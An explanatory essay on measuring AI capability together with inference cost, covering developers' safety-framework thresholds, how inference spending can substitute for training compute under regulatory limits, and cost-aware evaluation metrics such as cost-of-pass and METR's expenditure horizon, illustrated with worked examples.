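Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a cost limit. A company's models meet it if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would meet the threshold, but models that did the same work for $6 billion would not. The threshold therefore defines capability relative to a budget, which is based on the cost of the human staff. If costs fall tenfold a year, a model that costs 50 times as much as the staff today would meet the threshold in a year without any change to its function.

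The threshold can also be met if AI contributions double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic can base that judgment on what it expects as well as what it observes. In November 2026, the company announced that it had met this condition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and its rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. So a developer has already acted on a projection, though the projection was from one generation of models to the next, not from a small inference budget to a large one.

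A large budget helps only if evaluators know how to use it. In the 2024 review, Anthropic also found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. Both techniques use more inference to get a better result. Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, but said it would track such gaps in future.

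The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a test for the highest obtainable performance. Evaluators should approximate what the attackers in OpenAI's threat models could get out of a model, using high settings and the best available scaffolds, and treat the result as a lower bound. The framework sets no fixed amount of computation, and OpenAI's description of the highest level of cyber capability, "Critical", doesn't mention cost. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra reaches this level because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The classification would be the same whether this cost $100 or $10 million per system, although far fewer attackers could afford the higher price.

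*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. At each stage, the company considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An inference budget would fit into such a review, since an employee or customer allowed to run thousands of agents has a different kind of access from someone with a monthly subscription.

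Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, evaluators should give a model scaffolding suited to the systems people are likely to build with it. They also set alert thresholds below the dangerous level, so that a developer has time to react. This margin covers higher budgets as well as better models, but how much extra spending it covers depends on how steeply scores rise with spending. If scores rise 15 points with each tenfold increase, an alert threshold 15 points below the dangerous level allows for an attacker with ten times the evaluator's budget, but the state in the example has 10,000 times as much as the evaluator.

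The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with inference computation most directly. Developers that sign it agree to elicit a model's capabilities as well as relevant attackers could, including by adjusting the computation used at inference. They also agree to give evaluation teams enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs. The Code does not set a budget in tokens or dollars. A fixed budget would soon be out of date, but without one, two developers can follow the Code and still publish results that can't be compared. Requiring developers to publish the budgets they used would solve much of this problem.

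In autumn 2026, Anthropic also met a goal for testing its safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an internal automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Attackers could in principle build such a system too, so a safeguard's strength also depends on the attacker's budget.

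### Trading training for inference

Some rules classify a model by the computation used to train it, which regulators can check before anyone tests what the model can do. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed much stricter limits in an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and oversight for those above 10^22, and ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

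In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord examines what happens to such rules when developers rely more on inference. A developer could train a model just below a limit and make up for the missing training by using more compute on each answer. It could also let a model think for a long time, train the next model on the results, and repeat this until a model of the same size gives equally good answers quickly.

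*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a project for MIRI's fellowship programme, used published benchmark results to estimate to what extent inference can replace training. It grouped the results by training computation and number of output tokens, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70 percent on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million.

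He gives the exchange rate as 1.4 factors of ten in inference for each factor of ten saved in training, or about 25 times as many tokens. But his own token counts differ by a factor of only 14.4, which is 1.16 factors of ten. The published figure may come from reading "14 times" as "1.4 factors of ten". Both rates fall within an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, of one to two factors of ten. The difference grows quickly when more training is missing:

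| Training computation | Tokens needed, from his counts | Tokens needed, at his published rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 14 times | 25 times |
| One hundredth | 210 times | 630 times |
| One thousandth | 3,000 times | 16,000 times |

The last row corresponds to Ord's worry that extra inference could make a model trained with 10^24 operations perform like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla thinks this is unlikely, because performance stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every period he examined. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens. He therefore thinks the amount of training still limits what a model can do.

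This is less reassuring for dangerous tasks than for benchmark questions. His four main benchmarks consist of questions with definite answers, while AISI found models still improving on cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. He also notes that his analysis excludes picking the best result from repeated attempts. In McFadyen and colleagues' comparison, ten short runs often solved more tasks than one long run, so an attacker who can check the results may still make progress after single runs plateau.

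The computation usually increases by a smaller factor than the number of tokens, because a model with less training tends to have fewer weights and so uses fewer operations per token. Under a common rule for dividing computation between a model's size and its training data, a model with a tenth of the training computation has about a third as many weights. Using 14.4 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as many operations. Real models often depart from this rule, and developers don't publish the training computation of most closed models, so all of these exchange rates are rough.

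The exchange rate between training and inference also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, the larger of which took nine times as much computation to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of conversations with customers, the smaller model gained more. Each model has only two points per benchmark, so the exact ratios mean little. The results suggest that extra tokens do less to make up for a smaller model's missing training on harder tasks, because it gains less from them there, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite. This would help training limits stay effective for the tasks that matter most to safety.

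Training a new model on the results of long inference is harder to assess because developers do it in private. Ruiloba Portilla could show only that the conditions for it exist: models have become smaller relative to their training, and running them has become much cheaper. A limit on training computation would miss most of the computation involved unless it also counted the inference that produced the training data.

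A regulator could still use the exchange rate to set a cautious limit. Suppose it worries about anything as capable as a model trained with 10^25 operations and run at an ordinary budget, and it believes that some attackers can use 1,000 times as many tokens. Those three factors of ten in inference are equivalent to between 3/1.4 = 2.1 and 3/1.16 = 2.6 factors of ten in training, so the limit would have to fall to between 10^22.4 and 10^22.9 operations. If performance levels off before the attacker has used 1,000 times as many tokens, this limit would catch many models that pose no such danger. The regulator could respond by requiring an evaluation of models above the limit instead of banning them, and the evaluators would then have to test them at the budgets those attackers can use.

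## How to report capability together with cost

Evaluators who test a system at several budgets still have to publish the results in a form that lets others compare systems. Benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through tasks in many steps, have mostly ranked them by accuracy alone. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) showed that these rankings can mislead.

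Kapoor and colleagues reran three agents with some of the highest reported scores on the programming problems of HumanEval and compared them with much simpler methods. All three agents run their code and respond when it fails the example tests supplied with the problem. LDB debugs the code, Reflexion writes down what went wrong before it tries again, and LATS explores alternative ways of writing the program. One of the simpler methods, "warming", asks a model again, up to five times, and makes its output a little more random each time.

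Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents, with no significant difference over five runs of 164 problems. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50 percent more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. As far as Kapoor and colleagues knew, nobody who proposed such agents had compared them with simple retries on this benchmark. Repeated attempts may therefore explain the accuracy that people credited to planning and reflection, though these techniques could still help on harder problems.

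Repeated attempts can raise a score substantially if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15 percent with 1,000 attempts per problem and to over 30 percent with a million. They conclude that even evaluators who care only about finding better agent designs must control for cost.

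### Two systems whose curves cross

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. System W costs $0.10 per attempt. It solves 70 of the tasks with probability 0.1 per attempt and never solves the other 30. System S costs $1 per attempt and solves every task with probability 0.4. Attempts are independent, and a free checker recognises correct answers, so each system can retry until it succeeds or reaches its budget. After n attempts per task, the expected scores in percent are

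W: 70 × (1 − 0.9^n)

S: 100 × (1 − 0.6^n)

| Budget per task | Attempts by W | Score of W | Attempts by S | Score of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 1 | 7.0% | 0 | 0% |
| $1 | 10 | 45.6% | 1 | 40.0% |
| $2 | 20 | 61.5% | 2 | 64.0% |
| $2.50 | 25 | 65.0% | 2 | 64.0% |
| $5 | 50 | 69.6% | 5 | 92.2% |

S looks far better on a single attempt, with 40 percent against 7 for W. When both get the same budget, W is ahead at $1 and S at $2. W leads again from $2.40 until $3, which pays for a third attempt by S. After that S stays ahead because W can't exceed 70 percent.

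The second lead disappears if the limit applies to the average cost per task instead of the cost of each task. S could then make two attempts at half the tasks and three at the rest, which scores 71.2 percent at an average limit of $2.50. With such mixing, the curves cross only once, between $1.80 and $1.90. A report therefore has to state whether its budget is a cap on each task or an average.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

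The same Princeton group then built a leaderboard that records the cost of every run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total. Shared software starts each agent, logs its calls to the model and adds up tokens and dollars. The leaderboard then plots accuracy against cost for each benchmark and marks the Pareto frontier.

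The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.40 per million output tokens, was on the frontier for seven. Claude Opus 4.1, at $75, was on the frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but for three when the plot used tokens instead of dollars. Systems with the same score can differ greatly in cost. Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard's website, lists two that scored 9.2 percent on a test of scientific programming; one cost $111.11 to run and the other $1.74.

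The paper's abstract describes higher reasoning effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 out of 36 comparisons behind this claim include ties. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens, far less than the budgets in AISI's tests. To show how much the scaffold matters, the paper compares two runs with different scaffolds that scored nearly the same on a web benchmark but cost $171 and $1,577. The runs also used different models, so the scaffold may explain only part of the ninefold difference.

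The leaderboard has one point for each combination of model, scaffold and effort setting. In the example, it would show W at 7 percent for $0.10 and S at 40 percent for $1. Both would be on the frontier, but the plot would not show that W overtakes S when it gets ten attempts. The 2024 study made this kind of comparison with its simple retries. The leaderboard has also stopped adding new models while the group works on measuring reliability, so its results describe models from 2025.

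### Metrics from a system's own curve

In July 2026, METR published a note that defines the metrics one can calculate from a performance-cost curve. The table applies five of them to W and S, where s(x) is the score at a budget of x. In the table, a curve counts as flat when doubling the budget adds less than one point.

| Metric | Formula | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | s(x) for a chosen x | 45.6% at $1, 69.6% at $5 | 40.0% at $1, 92.2% at $5 |
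| Score at a plateau | s(x) where the curve becomes flat | 69.1%, from $4.10 | 99.0%, from $9 |
| Spending at fixed score | smallest x with s(x) ≥ target | $1.20 for 50%, never 80% | $2 for 50%, $4 for 80% |
| Returns to spending | s(2x) − s(x) | 15.9 points from $1, 1.0 from $4 | 24.0 points from $1, 11.3 from $4 |
| Score net of cost | ŝ, where U(ŝ, 0) = max U(s(x), x) | 22% if a solution is worth $3, 37% if $5 | 17% if $3, 50% if $5 |

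Most evaluations report the score at fixed spending. That is enough when every curve is flat at the chosen budget, but not for W and S, whose order changes between $1 and $5.

A plateau score avoids the need to choose a budget, but a curve that never flattens has no such score. Whether a curve is flat can also depend on the scale. Increasing S's budget from $9 to $18 adds less than one percentage point to its success rate, but it cuts failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, which matters a lot to a user who needs reliability. METR mentions a scale that shows this difference, −log₁₀(1 − p), which counts the "nines" in a success rate p, so that 99 percent is 2 and 99.9 percent is 3. On this scale, each extra dollar adds 0.22 to S's value at any budget, so S has no plateau.

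Estimates of falling prices measure the spending needed to reach a fixed score. That figure is infinite for a system that can't reach the target, and the ranking of systems depends on the target chosen, since W is cheaper at 50 percent but useless at 80 percent. METR points out that this metric would be enough if newer models only did the same things for less money, but AISI's tests suggest that they do more than that.

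One number can describe how a system's score improves with spending only if the curve is a straight line on suitable axes. This is the case, for example, if the score rises by a constant number of points per doubling of spending, or by a constant percentage for each percent of extra spending. W and S do neither, so their rate of improvement depends on where it is measured. A system with a steep curve can also have low scores.

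Calculating the score net of cost requires a utility function U, which expresses how much money a given score is worth. Suppose each solved task is worth $5 and only money actually spent counts. S needs 2.5 attempts on average, so its profit is $2.50 per task, the same as solving half the tasks at no cost. W should stop after 22 failures, because by then the task is probably one of the 30 it can't solve. Its profit is $1.86 per task, the same as solving 37 percent of the tasks at no cost. If a solution is worth only $3, W should stop after 15 failures and is the better choice, with a profit of $0.66 per task compared with $0.50 for S. This metric is the most useful one for a buyer who knows what a solution is worth. It can't be used when nobody knows, as in a safety evaluation where the value is whatever an attacker hopes to gain.

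### Comparing the curve with a person's

METR's other metrics compare the system's curve with the score that people reach for the same money. Suppose people can do all 100 tasks, and their time costs between $0 and $10 per task, spread evenly. A budget of $3 per task then covers 30 percent of the tasks, and $10 covers all of them. In the formulas, s_A is the system's curve, s_H is the human curve, and s⁻¹(q) is the spending needed to reach a score of q.

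| Metric | Formula | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent spending, system given $1 | s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) | $4.56 | $4.00 |
| The same, system given $5 | s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) | $6.96 | $9.22 |
| Expenditure horizon | largest x with s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) | $7.00 | $9.90 |
| Saving against a person | max of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x | $4.15 | $4.84 |
| Human cost divided by system cost, at 50% | s_H⁻¹(q) / s_A⁻¹(q) | 4.2 | 2.5 |

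The simplest human-relative measure only records whether a system beats the score that people reach with a given amount of work. METR's time horizons combine many results of this kind. Pass-or-fail grading hides the difference between 45.6 and 40 percent, since W and S with $1 each both beat a person with $3. Human-equivalent spending keeps that difference, but it requires the whole human curve, and the ranking still depends on the system's budget.

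The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which the system does at least as well as people with the same money. It uses the whole curve of score against budget for both the system and people, but it has no finite value if the system beats people at every budget. If the two curves have similar slopes, a small error in either can also move the crossing point a long way. The *saving* is the largest amount by which the system costs less than people for the same score. A buyer would stop paying for the system at the score where the saving is largest and hire people for the rest, so the metric assumes that people can take over from that score at their usual cost.

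The ratio of human cost to system cost can still be used when a system beats people at every budget. But the ratio depends on the score at which the costs are compared, unless the two curves differ only by a constant factor in cost. At a score of 80 percent, the ratio is 2 for S and zero for W, which never reaches that score.

### The NanoGPT experiment

In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) tried this metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight specified chips. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

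To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8 percent of the training time. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind the contest's other improvements from their code, and scaled those estimates up to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent saved, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

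Six models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments, which made up about 70 to 90 percent of the total in most runs. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

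Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon. After spending $3,300, it had made training about 1.3 percent faster, which is the gain METR would expect from $3,300 of human work. By the end of its run the gain was about 1.5 percent, while $10,000 of human work would have produced about 4 percent. Further spending added little because Opus mostly adjusted settings and soon ran out of useful adjustments, much as W runs out of tasks it can solve.

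The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models change places in the first row, although METR describes the ranking as roughly preserved. Opus's horizon grows 27-fold between the first two rows, while the human cost grows only 2.5-fold. The $14,400 is more than METR spent on any run, so it depends on an assumption about how the curve continues past $10,000.

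The true human cost is probably higher than $2,500. The estimate leaves out about 500 hours of background thinking that one contributor mentioned, and METR counted only about 1,650 hours for everyone's work on the contest. A higher human cost would lengthen the agents' horizons. Newer models might also do better, since METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder.

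### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a metric for tasks that one either solves or doesn't:

cost-of-pass = C / R

Here C is the average cost of an attempt at a problem and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average, so the expected cost of a correct answer is C/R. For S it is $1/0.4 = $2.50 on every task. For W it is $0.10/0.1 = $1 on 70 tasks and infinite on the other 30.

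One has to calculate the cost per correct answer for each problem separately, because W never solves 30 of the tasks, no matter how much one spends. Averaged over the whole benchmark, W solves 7 percent of tasks per attempt, and dividing $0.10 by 0.07 gives $1.43, which makes W look cheaper than S.

Erol and colleagues avoid infinite averages by adding a human expert who can solve any problem, and using whichever option is cheapest for each one. If the expert charges $10 per task, W and the expert together cost 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $10 = $3.70 per task, against $2.50 for S. If the expert charges less than $6, W and the expert are cheaper than S.

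These averages are for a user who knows in advance which tasks W can't solve. A user who doesn't know has to try W first and give up at some point. With a $10 expert, it is best to give up after 29 failures, and the average cost is then $4.87 instead of $3.70. If the user switches to S instead of the expert, giving up on W after 12 failures costs $2.11 per task on average, less than using S alone.

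In Erol and colleagues' tests, which used models from 2024 and early 2025, the best choice of model depended on the type of problem. A correct sum of two two-digit numbers cost about 400 times as much with OpenAI's o1 as with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On a mathematics competition, with an expert as the fallback, a correct answer cost $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B. Taking a majority vote over several answers, or asking a model to revise its own answer, rarely improved results enough to justify the cost.

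### Results without a free checker

Cheap attempts lose some of their advantage if each check costs money. If a check costs v, the cost-of-pass on the 70 tasks is (0.10 + v)/0.1 for W and (1 + v)/0.4 for S. These are equal at v = $0.20, and above that price S is cheaper on every task.

If nobody can check the answers, each system has to return one answer without knowing whether it is right. If it picks one of its attempts at random, retries don't improve its score, so W scores 7 percent and S scores 40 percent at every budget. W's plateau score falls from about 70 percent to 7 percent.

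A system could also return its most frequent answer. How well this works depends on how much the wrong answers vary. If they are all different, any answer that appears twice is correct, and the system has to guess only when no answer repeats. At $1, W then scores 21 percent and S scores 40. At $2 the scores are 44 for W and 40 for S, and at $5 they are 68 and 71. With a checker, W was ahead at $1 and S at $2, so removing the checker reverses both results. If the wrong answers are all the same, as when a question has one tempting mistake, voting lowers the score. With five attempts, S falls from 40 to 32 percent, and W with ten attempts almost never gets a task right.

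### What evaluators and laboratories publish now

ARC Prize made cost a required part of its results when OpenAI presented the preview of o3 at two very different spending levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the cheaper run took first place on the public leaderboard because it stayed within the $10,000 total limit. The more expensive run scored higher but did not qualify. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and connects the results for one model at different effort settings. Its notes still limit it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, although the cheapest GPT-6 Astra run in ARC Prize's report cost $17,332.

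ARC Prize also runs a competition in which every team works under the same strict limit on computation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 per task.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also sets a fixed limit. It consists of 68 mathematics problems posed or studied by Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each and must write a proof or disproof in Lean before it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. It can look up its remaining budget. Lean checks proofs at almost no cost, so a proof counts only if it is complete and correct.

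Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and that four other models solved none. The Astra run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five problems. The three additional solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have excluded them all.

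Epoch AI published these results separately and kept 3 percent as Astra's official score. This seems right, because the extra attempts varied the budget, the number of tries and the set-up together, so nobody can tell which change helped. They still show that 3 percent is not a plateau. The official score also depends on prices. If Astra's tokens had cost 25 percent more, the $247 proof would have cost $309, and the score would have been one problem instead of two.

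Laboratories' release tables are less informative. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 compared its scores with GPT-5.4's without showing how much thinking time each model had used, which is why Brown objected to it. Companies sometimes include costs. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 doubles Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task. If so, Opus 5 is the better choice at that level of spending, but one result for each model doesn't show how they compare at other budgets. METR mentions a fuller example from OpenAI, which published how likely a model is to solve one famous Erdős problem with different amounts of computation.

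### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a score and compare it with others if the report states:

- the lowest and highest budgets tested, and whether they limit each attempt, each task or the average;
- the unit of cost, with token counts as well as dollars, and the date of the prices;
- the number of attempts, and how the system or the evaluator chose the final answer;
- any feedback during the run, and whether users would have it too;
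- the system boundary, including who pays for tools, experiments and checking;
- whether the model knew its budget and how the evaluator would score it;
- whether the curve was still rising at the highest budget, and by how much over the last doubling.

Token counts and dollars serve different readers. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollars for people choosing a product, because that is what they will pay. They advise against dollars for research on models, because prices change and large companies can offer lower ones. If a report counts input, stored input and output tokens separately, buyers can recalculate the bill when prices change.

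Whether the model knows its budget matters, because a person with a week to finish a job works differently from one with a day. METR recommends telling both people and AI systems their budget and how the evaluator will score them, though it is unclear how much difference this makes.

The main objection to such reports is expense. One attempt by W and S at all 100 tasks costs $110, while retrying each task until it succeeds or $5 has been spent on it costs about $450. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark on their leaderboard because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

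However, the highest budget accounts for most of the expense, so adding lower ones costs little. If the model makes independent retries, the run at the highest budget also gives the results for all lower ones. If W solves a task on its 14th attempt, the task counts as solved at every budget from $1.40 upwards. A model that knows its budget needs a separate run for each one, but with budgets of $1, $10 and $100, the two smaller ones add at most 11 percent to the cost. An evaluator who can't afford the highest budget on every task can try it on a random sample. With 20 tasks and a score near 50 percent, the standard error is about 11 points, which is small enough to detect a large gain.

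The other objection is that people want one number per system, because they can't sort a list of curves. Often one number is enough. If all the curves are flat, a report can give the plateau scores, and if one system was better than another at every budget tested, the report can say so. When curves cross, two scores per system show most of what a reader needs. For example, W scores 46 percent at $1 per task and 70 percent at $5, where it has almost stopped improving, while S scores 40 percent at $1 and 92 percent at $5, where it is still improving.
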